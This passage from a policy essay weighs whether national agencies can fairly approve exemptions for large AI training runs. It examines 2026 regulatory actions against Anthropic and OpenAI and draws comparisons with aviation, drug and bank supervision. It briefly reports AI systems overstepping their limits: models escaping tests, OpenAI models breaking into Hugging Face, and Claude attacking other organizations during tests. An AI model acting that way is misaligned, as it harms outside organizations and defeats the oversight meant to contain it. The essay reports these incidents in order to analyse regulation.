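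AI also lacks a long record of accidents. The FAA could estimate how many more MAX aircraft would crash because it had data on flights and failures, but nobody has comparable data on advanced AI. Whether this lack of data helps the developer depends on who has the burden of proof. The French agency demanded strong evidence before it would withdraw a drug, so uncertainty about the drug's harm helped Servier. Under a general ban on large training runs, the developer would have to justify an exception, so missing data should make refusal more likely. The absence of past disasters could still make officials complacent. Incidents in which models escape from tests provide some evidence, but it is hard to know what they imply about more capable models.

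On balance, these differences probably make a national AI approver more likely to be lenient than a bank supervisor, unless its government takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. Government attitudes might matter more than the details of the approval procedure.

### How regulators treat AI firms now

American authorities have recently been tough on some American developers. The Commerce Department's export directive of June 12, 2026 applied only to Anthropic and covered access by any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic promptly cut off access for everyone. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

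On June 26, Anthropic said the government had allowed a limited release of Mythos, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commerce Department ended all the directive's restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

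The government singled out a domestic firm, which does not look like simple home bias. But the order mainly kept foreigners from using finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. A government that wanted to keep the best AI for its own country might have done the same. The quick reversal could mean that the company had solved the problem or that officials had given in. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the order and the reasons for ending it.

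The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is another test. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each company's 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

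Curi writes that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appears to confirm the company's warning to investors that its views on AI safety could lead to disproportionate scrutiny, but the evidence is fairly thin. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, and the agency planned to send demands to more organizations. Companies also list almost any risk in their stock market filings, so the warning itself proves little.

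Still, a national approver could discriminate among domestic firms. President Trump publicly attacked Anthropic's chief executive in September, and the company's filing mentions the risk that officials might apply rules to it selectively. Political connections also made a difference among domestic firms in Huang's survey. If the approver depended on the president, a developer's political standing might matter more than its safety record.

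That dependence is plausible. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit (now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about their independence. The White House's voluntary accord with developers is also largely cooperative. On December 3 the heads of the White House task force and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Agreeing on deadlines may make the companies more willing to comply, but a regulator that needs their consent to set a deadline is not in a strong position to refuse their requests.

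The European Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of the same two companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked at least three other organizations during tests.

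The US government is investigating the companies too, so the European scrutiny is weak evidence of hostility to American firms. The Commission reportedly wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU. The model would predict that question from an authority that counts harm at home, though the answer may also affect the Commission's legal powers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption covers incidents during tests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the Commission interpreted the exemption narrowly for American developers and broadly for a European one such as Mistral, that would be evidence of home bias. Making this comparison would require a similar incident at a European company, and no such comparison exists yet.

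The two investigations offer a rare chance to compare how a domestic and a foreign regulator treat the same firms over similar incidents. So far the FTC, the domestic regulator, has not been obviously softer. It has demanded testimony, while the Commission has only requested information. But the FTC enforces consumer protection law and the Commission enforces the AI Act, so even a large difference in the results would not prove that the domestic regulator was lenient. Neither investigation is about whether to let a firm train a model, where the national interest in approval would be much stronger.

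### The case for national approval

There are good arguments for leaving at least part of the job to national agencies, mainly that they have local knowledge. Haselmann and colleagues explain that local supervisors may be better at evaluating what firms tell them and at adapting decisions to local conditions. In their data, the models of banks that stayed under national supervision improved. A domestic agency might also get more candid answers, because developers would be reluctant to show their code to a rival country's inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that international verification could leak sensitive information.

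Haselmann and colleagues also mention the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 argument that competition between jurisdictions improves public services. The argument is less convincing for training exemptions. If a town runs its schools badly, its own residents suffer and may leave, whereas a country that attracted developers with lenient approvals would keep much of the benefit while other countries shared the harm.

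National agencies are also easier to hold accountable, because courts can review their decisions and legislators can summon their officials. Much of what is known about the MAX, the Irish banks and Mediator comes from official inquiries in the regulators' own countries, and an international agency might be harder to investigate so thoroughly. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic, in its response to the June directive, supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear". Anthropic would benefit from a predictable process, as would everyone else.

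American practice has not met that standard. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration has not published its testing framework and declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two. Even a fully transparent agency would answer mainly to its own country's voters, so its accountability would do little for people abroad who bore most of the risk.

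National agencies can also act quickly. The Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models almost immediately, while an international council might have taken longer to act. Speed matters more for stopping a training run than for granting an exemption, because a few weeks' wait for an exemption usually loses the developer money rather than endangering lives, although a delayed medical model could be an exception. A national agency could therefore be allowed to halt training alone but need another country's agreement to exempt it. This would use the agency's knowledge and speed while adding a second check on exemptions, where it is most likely to be lenient toward domestic firms.
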